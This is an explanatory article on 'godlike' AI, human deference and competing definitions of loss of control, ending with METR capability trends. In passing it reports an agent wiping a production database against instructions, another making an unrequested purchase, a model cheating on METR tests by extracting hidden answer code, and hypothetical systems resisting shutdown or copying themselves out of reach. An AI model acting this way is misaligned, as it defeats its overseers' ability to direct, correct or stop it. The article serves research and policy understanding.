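# Treating AI as godlike: human deference, overconfidence and the loss of control over systems people do not understand

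## Why do people call AI godlike, and what is the worry?

Godlike AI is artificial intelligence that people imagine or treat as having power, knowledge or authority far beyond those of humans. The phrase can describe what a machine can do, how its users regard it, or what its builders hope to make, and writers often switch between these meanings without saying so. The worry is that AI may gain power faster than people learn how it works, that its users may defer to it as they would to a higher authority, and that its builders may be too confident that they can control it. Researchers call the possible result loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems or the processes handed over to those systems.

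The comparison with gods is older than today's AI. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener made it at book length in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), which won a posthumous National Book Award (The Marginalian, 2019). Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. One of his examples was a checkers program by A. L. Samuel of IBM that improved with experience. Today's systems also learn, on a vastly larger scale, and much of the worry comes from how they learn.

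### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can summarise a document, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry, whereas an older program did one job. Conventional software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote, so when it goes wrong the programmer can look for the faulty line. A frontier model has no such instructions behind its answers. It learns its tasks from data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce.

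The model is a network of small processing units, loosely inspired by the brain's neurons and arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Data enters at the first layer, and each layer turns its input into something more abstract. In a model for images, the early layers may come to pick out edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Nobody programs the network to detect edges. During training, the network produces an output, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does better. The algorithm repeats this over a very large body of data. A model trained on enough Romantic poetry can recognise a new poem in the style and write another, although no one gave it a definition of Romantic poetry.

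Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine the meaning of a sentence. After the initial training, developers refine the model further and let it use extra computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, but Bengio and colleagues credit recent gains increasingly to these later techniques. They estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

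Developers choose the data, the design of the network and the measure of success, and the training procedure then sets the network's parameters. A company can have a model that does valuable work without being able to explain how. Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood" and that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot has time to ignore it, but an agent may send an email or delete a file before anyone can stop it. Bengio and colleagues argue that autonomy in general leaves people less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

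Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims that its developers or users intend. Wiener explained why a machine built for a purpose may not serve that purpose. He defined a learning system as one that adjusts its method to do better by some criterion of merit, so what it learns to do depends on that criterion. He illustrated the danger with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. A man from their son's employer then tells them that their son has died in an accident at the factory, and offers them £200. Wiener expected learning machines to follow their instructions just as literally. If programmers set one to win a war game, it will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless they have included survival in the definition of victory.

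People usually escape this trap by watching intermediate results and changing course before it is too late. They can't do this with a machine that no one can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-regulating car unless it had a handle by which he could take over. He concluded more generally that a goal-seeking mechanism "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to, which is very nearly the modern alignment problem.

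Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Writers distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a system that can do any task humans can. The gap between them may be smaller than the names suggest, since speed alone could greatly increase what a machine can do. In a 2015 essay, the American writer Sam Harris imagined a computer that was no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but ran a million times faster. It would do about 20,000 years of their work in a week.

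### Capability, attitude and ambition

On 9 September 2009, the biologist E. O. Wilson spoke at Harvard with fellow biologist James Watson. The moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. According to Harvard Magazine's report of the evening, *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, Wilson answered yes, if we are honest and smart, but said the real problem was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", a combination he considered terrifically dangerous. He was speaking of technology in general, so the remark is not evidence about AI in particular. Wilson used "god-like" to describe what technology can do, and he saw the danger in the mismatch between that capability and the emotions and institutions of the people who hold it.

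Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, a leading developer of frontier models, applied the word to AI itself. In his April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, he wrote "God-like AI" because he thought "AGI" failed to convey the enormity of the technology (Hogarth, 2023). He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He added that no such system existed yet.

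This is a forecast about a machine, and one could in principle check whether a given system fits it. Hogarth's next step is of another sort. Such an AI, he wrote, "could be a force beyond our control or understanding", a sentence that Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), a recommendation of the essay, picked out the same week. Being beyond control is a relation between the machine and the people around it, and nothing in the definition settles it. A computer could transform the world and still stop when its operators told it to. (Some early readers also found the phrase sensationalist.)

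A claim of godlike capability can also be narrow. Hogarth quotes Ke Jie, the Go champion who lost in 2017 to a program made by the company DeepMind, as saying that the program had become "like a god of Go". His praise was for how it played Go, and gave no reason to rely on the program for anything else.

Ke's remark also expresses some awe. Wiener had argued that "omnipotence" and "omniscience" are only loose ways of asserting very great power and knowledge, and that they express "an emotion of reverence" more than any exact statement. Used this way, "godlike" describes the speaker's attitude, which a person can hold toward any machine, even a weak one.

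Wiener describes this attitude in the "gadget worshiper", an engineer or organiser who has lost patience with the unreliability of human beings and is delighted to find a subordinate that never talks back. Part of the attraction is the machine's speed and accuracy. Wiener suspected that such people also wanted to escape blame for a dangerous decision by shifting it onto "a mechanical device which one cannot fully understand but which has a presumed objectivity". He compared this to castaways drawing lots to decide whom they will eat, and to the blank cartridges that let each member of a firing squad believe that he did not kill. He offered these as analogies and admitted that the motive is hard to establish in any particular case.

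The analogies are still useful because the castaways do not think the lots are divine. People can hand a decision to something opaque without holding religious beliefs about it. Despite its title, Wiener's book treats religion "only secondarily", as a reviewer for The Harvard Crimson wrote in May 1964.

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, takes the religious comparison more literally. He compares the traditional attributes of God with those of an imagined superintelligence: omnipotence with computing power, omniscience with access to information, and omnipresence with the internet. He claims that people might credit such a machine with infallibility and stop questioning it, though he does not claim that it would be a deity. He calls the resulting form of government a "technocratic theocracy".

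One of Uyar's scenarios shows how this could happen. An AI that manages the world's health care has eradicated several diseases and saved millions of lives. During a terrible pandemic, it proposes sacrificing a small group of people to save millions more. The public has good reason to trust its medical calculations. The danger is that people will also trust it on the moral question, even though its success in curing disease does not show whether the sacrifice is right. Uyar's paper is a philosophical argument with no experiment. The existence of AI churches might suggest that actual users feel something like this, but surveys and observation would be needed to find out.

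"Godlike" can also describe an ambition. "We seem to be in the process of building a God," Harris (2015) wrote in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, and he thought it a good time to wonder whether it would be a good one. He was answering a question from the website Edge, "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?" Nearly 200 public intellectuals answered it in January 2015, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Harris argued that machines will probably surpass their makers, because the brain shows that ordinary matter can produce general intelligence and people will keep improving computers unless some disaster stops them. He thought even a perfectly obedient machine might bring chaos, through extreme concentration of wealth or panic among rival states, and that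 obedience looked hard to guarantee. It also troubled him that a handful of people in one company might decide for everybody.

The subject of that sentence is "we". Harris describes a project and complains about the people carrying it out. Hogarth, who knew many of them, tried to explain why they continue despite risks that some had publicly acknowledged. From conversations with industry leaders and from their statements, he drew three motives. They believe success would be hugely good for humanity, they have persuaded themselves that the outcome will be better if their own organisation is in control, and they want to be remembered. This is an insider's impression, and the word "God-like" is his; the companies' stated goal is AGI. The belief about being in control makes sense only for someone who already assumes that the winner of the race will be able to control what it has built.

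Wiener used the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* to ask whether a creator can play a significant game with his own creature, one that the creator may lose. He wrote that an inventor who builds a machine to play games against takes on the role of "a limited creator".

### The worry as an argument

Put together, these strands make an argument whose steps are easier to judge once they stand apart:

1. The power of AI systems grows faster than people's understanding of them.
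2. People tend to defer to systems that they do not understand, especially when those systems usually perform well.
3. The builders of AI overrate the safeguards with which they mean to control it.
4. People control a system only if someone can notice that it is going wrong, is willing to overrule it, and has a means of stopping it that works.
5. Therefore people can lose control of AI without anyone choosing to give it up.

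Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims about the pace of research, the behaviour of users and the judgment of engineers. Evidence could count for or against each of them, although someone first has to say how to measure "power" or "understanding". Premise 4 is a conceptual claim about what control involves, and a critic would attack it by proposing a better definition. The conclusion is only that such a loss of control is possible, which leaves open how likely it is and how soon it might come.

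The premises work together because each removes a different check. People who do not understand a system well may miss its errors. A user who does notice something odd may assume that the machine is right. If someone tries to turn the machine off, the off switch may fail, and there may be no backup because the builders trusted the first switch. The argument does not require anyone to choose to give up control, or the machine to be hostile.

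Wiener linked misplaced trust in safeguards to poor understanding. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks, but only because they know that pumps explode. Such a "failsafe" has very little value against a danger that nobody has recognised, and Wiener insisted that it was not a sufficient precaution.

Even so, each empirical premise can be true while the other two are false. AI might advance beyond anyone's understanding while the public distrusts it and its builders expect their safeguards to fail, so that people keep it away from anything important. People can also defer to technology that engineers fully understand, such as calculators. Uyar observes that nobody cross-checks a one-dollar calculator when it multiplies two five-digit numbers. And an engineer may trust the safety valve of a simple machine too much, even though he understands the machine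 and no one reveres it.

The five steps do not require superintelligence. An agent of ordinary ability would satisfy them if it ran a process that its supervisors no longer followed or questioned, and if the means of stopping it were weaker than its builders believed.

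## What does "loss of control over AI" mean?

The fear that machines might take control is nearly as old as the computer. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He mentioned *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that destroyed its machines for fear of what they might become. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines in the novel never take control. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, located the problem more in a machine's objectives, which may not match human values, than in its intelligence. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't do so once it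 is off.

Turing and Russell could make their case without saying exactly when control is lost. People who write laws or plan for emergencies need a test, and they have proposed several that conflict. A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see.

### A hospital hands over its triage

Suppose a large city hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations and staff shifts and to handle triage, which means deciding the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. The vendor built the system on a frontier model and set it to shorten the average wait. Nurses may overrule it if they write down a reason, and in the first month they overrule one ranking in ten. Waits fall by a third. After a year, hardly anyone overrules the system, and the hospital has laid off its scheduling clerks.

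Then a doctor notices that elderly patients with vague symptoms are waiting far too long. These patients take a long time to examine, so the system lowers the average wait by putting quicker cases ahead of them. Nobody told it to do this, though every ranking appears on a screen. The vendor can switch the system off within minutes, but the hospital would then need about six weeks to hire and train new clerks, and would have to cancel thousands of operations in the meantime. No patient has been seriously harmed yet. Has the hospital lost control?

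### The official definitions

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control differently in the two editions of their survey. The first, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), defines it as one or more AI systems running beyond anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The second keeps the first part of this definition but says that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". It therefore includes situations that people know how to end, if ending them would be "extremely costly".

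The emergency planning in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* depends on this difference between a loss of control that is costly to reverse and one that is impossible to reverse. In that paper, an irreversible loss need not mean extinction, since humanity might survive in a marginal position that it could never leave. Permanent loss of control need not even be a catastrophe. The 2025 edition of the safety report gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

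Because of the word "anyone's", it doesn't count as loss of control if a criminal steals an AI system and steers it successfully. The public has a serious problem, but someone still controls the system.

Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter to active loss of control, in which an AI system acts against or around human oversight. They argue that the system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A setting is more dangerous when the system works on something critical, can act through many channels, and has permission to act on its own. The tendency could come from a fault in training or from someone telling the system to resist oversight. The 2025 edition quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who thinks "we should not resist succession" by AI.

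Passive loss of control happens when people stop exercising real oversight, even if the AI has no such tendency. Bengio and colleagues associate it with the broad adoption of AI and over-reliance on it for decisions. The 2025 edition noted that researchers had studied it very little. The hospital is a small example. Its system has plenty of opportunity because it decides who sees a doctor first, and its supervisors have stopped supervising it, though it shows no tendency to undermine them.

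The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes loss-of-control risks as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a ...". The fuller text, which appears in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also lists ways in which these risks may arise, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. These are only possible causes, so people could lose control of a model that does none of them. The definition applies whether or not people can regain control.

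Read literally, the Code's definition covers a great deal. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. Another agent made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The user could not reliably direct the system in either case. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases. The Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely from the model to the products that depend on it.

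California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control, but a US federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the same year does. Its definition includes an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", pursues goals other than those its designers or operators intended, or subverts a shutdown mechanism.

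In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) use "loss of control" only when a system departs from its authorised constraints so far that its operator can no longer prevent or limit unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state.

The hospital gets these verdicts:

| Definition | Has the hospital lost control? | Deciding fact |
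|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | No | The vendor can switch the system off, and the way back is clear |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | Probably not | Going back is very costly, but the vendor still has control |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Staff wanted the sickest patients first, and for months the system did something else |
| EU Code, as Stix and colleagues read it | No | One hospital has no significant impact on the EU market |
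| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody has died or suffered an injury |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | The system pursues a goal that its operators did not intend |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Probably not | The system never broke a constraint that anyone had set |

The hospital has lost control only under definitions that count any departure from what its staff intended. If an elderly man died in the waiting room, California's law might apply, even though the system and its supervisors would have behaved no differently. If the system responded to a shutdown order by copying itself to servers that nobody could trace, both editions of the safety report would count this as a loss of control, because no one could then stop the system.

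In the hardest variation, the vendor goes out of business. Nobody can now correct the rankings, and the hospital can only switch the system off, which would be too costly. The 2026 definition requires both that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly. But an off switch that is too costly to use may give the hospital no real control, in which case the cost itself puts the system outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues do not say how high the cost must be, or for whom.

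Stix and colleagues found further disagreements in the wider literature. Some writers expect loss of control only from AI more intelligent than humans, while Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Usage in other industries did not settle the question because it also varies. In motoring the phrase can mean that a car leaves the driver's intended path, and in nuclear energy it can mean a runaway chain reaction or missing radioactive material.

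### Four kinds of control

In a 2020 paper on whether people can control AI at all, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguished four kinds of control. His example was a self-driving car whose passenger asks it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and might stop at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

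Suppose a nurse tells the hospital's system to send a patient to bay 4, which an infectious patient has just left. Under explicit control, the system sends the new patient there at once. Under implicit control, it has the bay cleaned first. Under aligned control, it infers that she wants a bed with a heart monitor and finds a free one elsewhere. Under delegated control, it would have placed the patient before she said anything.

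Each step relieves people of some work and some chances to make a mistake, and each also moves part of the decision from the person to the machine. By the last step the machine is in charge, however well it looks after people. (Yampolskiy also argues that nobody could fully control a superintelligence, which is a separate claim about what is possible.)

On this scheme, the hospital lost control gradually. It bought a system that nurses could overrule, but as they stopped overruling it, the hospital ended up with delegated control that nobody had chosen. Delegation might have been defensible if the system had been optimizing for the patients' good rather than a short average wait.

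### How severe, and how hard to stop

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two views of loss of control. In the older view, which the paper associates with Russell, a highly capable system either remains under human control or does not. In the newer view, control comes in degrees, and people may lose it slowly, as in theories of gradual disempowerment. The paper favors the newer view and adds that loss of control is a property of the whole setting in which a model operates, not of the model alone.

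Stix and colleagues offer the most detailed scale. Its first axis is severity, which means how many people an event affects and how badly. The second is persistence, which means how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt the damage it has already started. For example, a system that released a virus might be easy to switch off, but the epidemic could continue.

They define three degrees of loss of control on these axes. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and human extinction is the main example.

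To draw the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost, which they used as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. They converted each cost into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in US dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 therefore scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, with each tenfold increase adding about 7 points. Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. This is the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, that a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security used to classify a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded range, including engineered pandemics, a war and attacks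 on critical infrastructure. The other four ended in human extinction. Since none fell below the line, Stix and colleagues concluded that researchers do not mean deviation when they refer to loss of control, and that nothing so far had qualified as loss of control. They wrote this in November 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

The absence of low-cost scenarios is weak evidence about what the term means, because people who write about AI disasters tend to choose dramatic ones. A report on catastrophic risk would be unlikely to include a botched hospital rota. A larger weakness is that the scenarios contained little information about persistence, so the same cost estimate was used for both axes. Every point therefore falls on a diagonal line, and the graph cannot show an event that is terrible but brief, or mild but almost impossible to undo. Stix and colleagues present the graph as experimental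 and invite better measures. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, which removes much of what other writers call passive loss of control.

Suppose the delays and six weeks of disruption at the hospital cost $30 million. That scores 51, which counts as a deviation. If 3,000 hospitals bought the same system and each lost the same amount, the total would be $90 billion, which scores 74 and counts as bounded loss of control. Yet the relationship between the staff and the system in each hospital would not have changed. The scale is useful to a government deciding which emergencies to prepare for, but less useful to hospital managers who want to know whether they are still in charge.

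### Control as the ability to set and reach goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers describe the loss of control without explaining what control is. They define being in control as being able to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to "reliably achieve those goals". By this definition, someone who aims to travel faster than light is not in control, because the goal is impossible. Someone who aims to win the lottery is not in control either, because they could win but cannot do so reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does.

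This definition does not include control over AI. For Chin and colleagues, power over the things around us matters only so far as it helps us get what we want. Their analogy is a farmer who gets a great harvest but stays hungry because they can't cook.

They call whoever sets the goal an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach it a system. An entity can be a person, a company or a loose group such as the world's mathematicians. They express the relation between a goal *g* and a system *s* as a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that returns yes or no. An entity is in control of a goal if it has some system for which the function returns yes. The hospital is therefore in control of the goal of short waits but has lost control of the goal of treating the sickest patients first. The vendor is still in control because its only goal was to bring down the average.

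For the answer to be yes, four conditions have to hold, and the hospital can fail each of them.

**Goal setting.** An entity must be able to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. A parliament can't set goals on an issue where it is deadlocked. A tourist who won't give up a blocked route loses the whole holiday. The hospital would lack this ability if its managers wanted to replace "short waits" with "sickest first" but no longer had anyone who could turn that into a workable triage policy.

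**A working control loop** must repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Sensing failed on Air France Flight 447, when ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the crew lost control. Decision-making failed before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, when NASA managers launched the space shuttle although engineers had identified the danger cold weather posed to its seals. Intervention fails when a truck's brakes don't work, or when the right antibiotic arrives too late. In the hospital, a dashboard that displays only the average wait would hide the elderly patients at the back of the queue. A nurse might notice them but decide that the system must be right. If she did complain, the vendor might not correct the fault for months.

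**Requisite variety** is a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued in 1956 that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do, and only what it will actually do keeps anyone in control. The hospital's nurses are allowed to overrule every ranking. But if writing the reason for each decision takes four minutes, a nurse can overrule at most 15 rankings in an hour, and after a train crash 60 patients may arrive in that time.

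**Goal alignment.** The goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. A delivery company can let its drivers decide how to drive, as long as they want to arrive on time. The hospital's goal is to save lives, but its triage software minimises an average. Chin and colleagues call this vertical misalignment. Misalignment can also be horizontal, between parts at the same level. The scheduling software might fill every bed with patients for planned operations to keep the surgeons busy, when the triage software has to assign beds to emergency patients.

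The last two conditions often conflict. Nurses who are free to use their own judgment can deal with surprises that the rules don't cover, but some will use that freedom badly. Strict rules keep everyone working towards the same goal but leave them fewer ways to respond, so a hospital that tightens its rules to regain control of one thing may lose control of another.

Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, a possibility the official definitions do not suggest. They give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Judges can no longer reliably hold fair trials, even though the systems that produce the fakes do not run the courts. AI therefore does not need to be close to superintelligent to cause a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues say that the potential for such losses has long existed.

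This breadth is also the main objection to their account. If control means reliably achieving goals, a bus company whose buses run late has lost some of it, and a term that also covers late buses is a poor warning of disaster. Stix and colleagues worry about this kind of "crying wolf". Chin and colleagues can answer that losses differ in level, so a company may miss a minor goal and still achieve the larger goal that the minor one served. Deciding which losses are serious still requires judging their severity.

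A subtler difficulty is that Chin and colleagues let the context and the people who set the goals determine what counts as plausible and reliable. The hospital's managers could therefore appear to regain control by dropping "sickest first" and declaring that short waits were always the aim. Chin and colleagues can reply that an entity fails when it drifts towards goals that threaten its more important ones. That reply works as long as the managers still admit that saving lives is more important.

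### Can people lose control that they never had?

Some critics reject the phrase "loss of control over AI" because, they argue, people never had control to lose. Chin and colleagues trace this argument to Lee (2021).

People ordinarily use "control" to mean something weaker than certainty. If control required certainty, nobody would control anything, because any plan can fail and no system can handle every disturbance, as Chin and colleagues accept. A shepherd with a good dog controls a flock without controlling each sheep at every moment, and would lose that control if the dog ran away.

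The argument is stronger for AI models in particular. The hospital's staff never set the model's weights or understood how it ranked patients, so they arguably never controlled the model. But they did control triage, the order in which patients saw a doctor, and a year later they had lost that control, whether or not they had ever controlled the model.

The objection does expose a weakness in the EU's wording. A developer that released a model it had never been able to direct would not, strictly, be "losing the ability" to direct it, but the public would be in at least as much danger. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by referring to systems that "operate outside of anyone's control".

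Watson and Brezovec (2025) go further and treat control over societies as a collapsing fantasy. They follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in arguing that political systems have their own internal logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never command them. They recommend "attunement", which means watching how a system works and acting in ways that fit its logic. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call control. They add that without the word we could not distinguish someone who can steer a system towards a goal from someone who can't. This difference matters to patients, for example, because a hospital that can still change its triage policy is in a better position than one that can't.

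### Is control always good?

In 2022, the philosopher Sven Nyholm objected to the assumption behind the debate that control over AI is good and losing it is bad. According to Chin and colleagues, he argues that control has several dimensions, such as whether it is direct and whether it is robust. Self-control is usually good, but control over others often is not, as in slavery, so some forms of control over AI might also be wrong.

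The comparison with slavery holds only if people can wrong an AI system. Nothing about the hospital's scheduling software suggests that they can wrong it. A future system might be different, and then the people who controlled it would owe it a justification.

Even so, the objection would not show that people should give up all control. Vacek replied to Nyholm in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. Chin and colleagues' definition supports a similar position for a different reason, because it allows people to keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. Hospitals have this kind of control over their surgeons. A hospital can decide which operations its surgeons may perform, review their results and suspend one who endangers patients, but it does not own them or direct each movement of their hands, and it would be wrong to try.

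## Does AI develop faster than people can understand and govern it?

The complaint that inventions advance faster than people can adapt to them is at least a century old. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn called it "cultural lag". He divided culture into material things, such as machines and buildings, and the laws, customs and beliefs that people adapt to them, and argued that the material things usually change first. In one of his examples, factory machines were injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but an injured worker still had to sue the employer under rules that suited small workshops. Laws that guaranteed compensation spread only after about 1910.

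Ogburn expected the law to catch up eventually, but the philosopher Günther Anders was less hopeful. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings", 1956), he described a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. His main example was the atomic bomb. A few people can kill a hundred thousand with it, but nobody can picture a hundred thousand deaths, let alone mourn them. Anders thought people should deliberately train their imagination, because it would not grow to match the weapon by itself.

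Wiener worried about a much shorter delay. In a 1960 article in *Science*, four years before *God and Golem, Inc.*, he pointed out that a driver who sees a wall too late will hit it, however well he understands the car. Criticism of a machine's actions may likewise come too late to matter. He therefore wanted people to be quite sure of a machine's purpose before they started it.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that arises even when people respond quickly. They can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is expensive. The hospital that handed its triage to an AI system faced this dilemma on a small scale. It could have gone back to its clerks cheaply in the first month, but by the time it had a reason to,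 a year later, going back was no longer cheap. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct later.

The "pacing problem" is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and his co-editors Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the term in the subtitle of a 2011 book on emerging technologies. Marchant argued that the gap arises because legislators write laws as if current technology would stay the same, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at revising those laws.

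These accounts imply different remedies. Slower invention would give Ogburn's legislators and Marchant's agencies time to catch up, but it would not help Wiener's driver, who needs a slower car or better brakes. It would help with Collingridge's dilemma only if people could learn about a technology's harms before they depended on it. Anders's gap could remain even if invention stopped. The pace of AI is therefore direct evidence for only some of these arguments.

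### How fast are the systems improving?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

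p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which its chance of success is one half. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works without help. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

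METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at less than four minutes. GPT-5, from 2025, reached 214 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current figures differ somewhat.

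The last figure rests on the fewest models, so it may not reflect the current speed. Estimates are also least certain for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been putting a rising share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and the commentary predicted that the boost from this would fade once that share was large.

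By May 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are "unreliable with our current task suite". Another problem emerged in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

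METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), summarizes its findings: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward works best when a computer can check the answer, which may be why models' judgment lags behind their coding and mathematics.

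Models have neared the top score on other tests even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. That score depended on a "harness", software that manages a model's memory and actions, with features that OpenAI had designed. The same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's neutral harness. Even the lower score is a large gain in six months, though the foundation cautioned that its closed puzzles lack the real world's open-ended complexity.

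GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, is closer to ordinary work. It gives agents up to eight hours for tasks in 11 fields, and in finance an agent may have to find what it needs among thousands of files. The best agent completed 12% of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters lowered some of the scores. The results are good evidence that the strongest models still fail at most long professional tasks, but they give little indication of how long that will last, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 also began near zero.

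### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A trend in test scores could continue simply because companies keep buying more chips. It would be more worrying if AI were accelerating the research that produces better AI. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human help, and each generation takes less time to build than the last.

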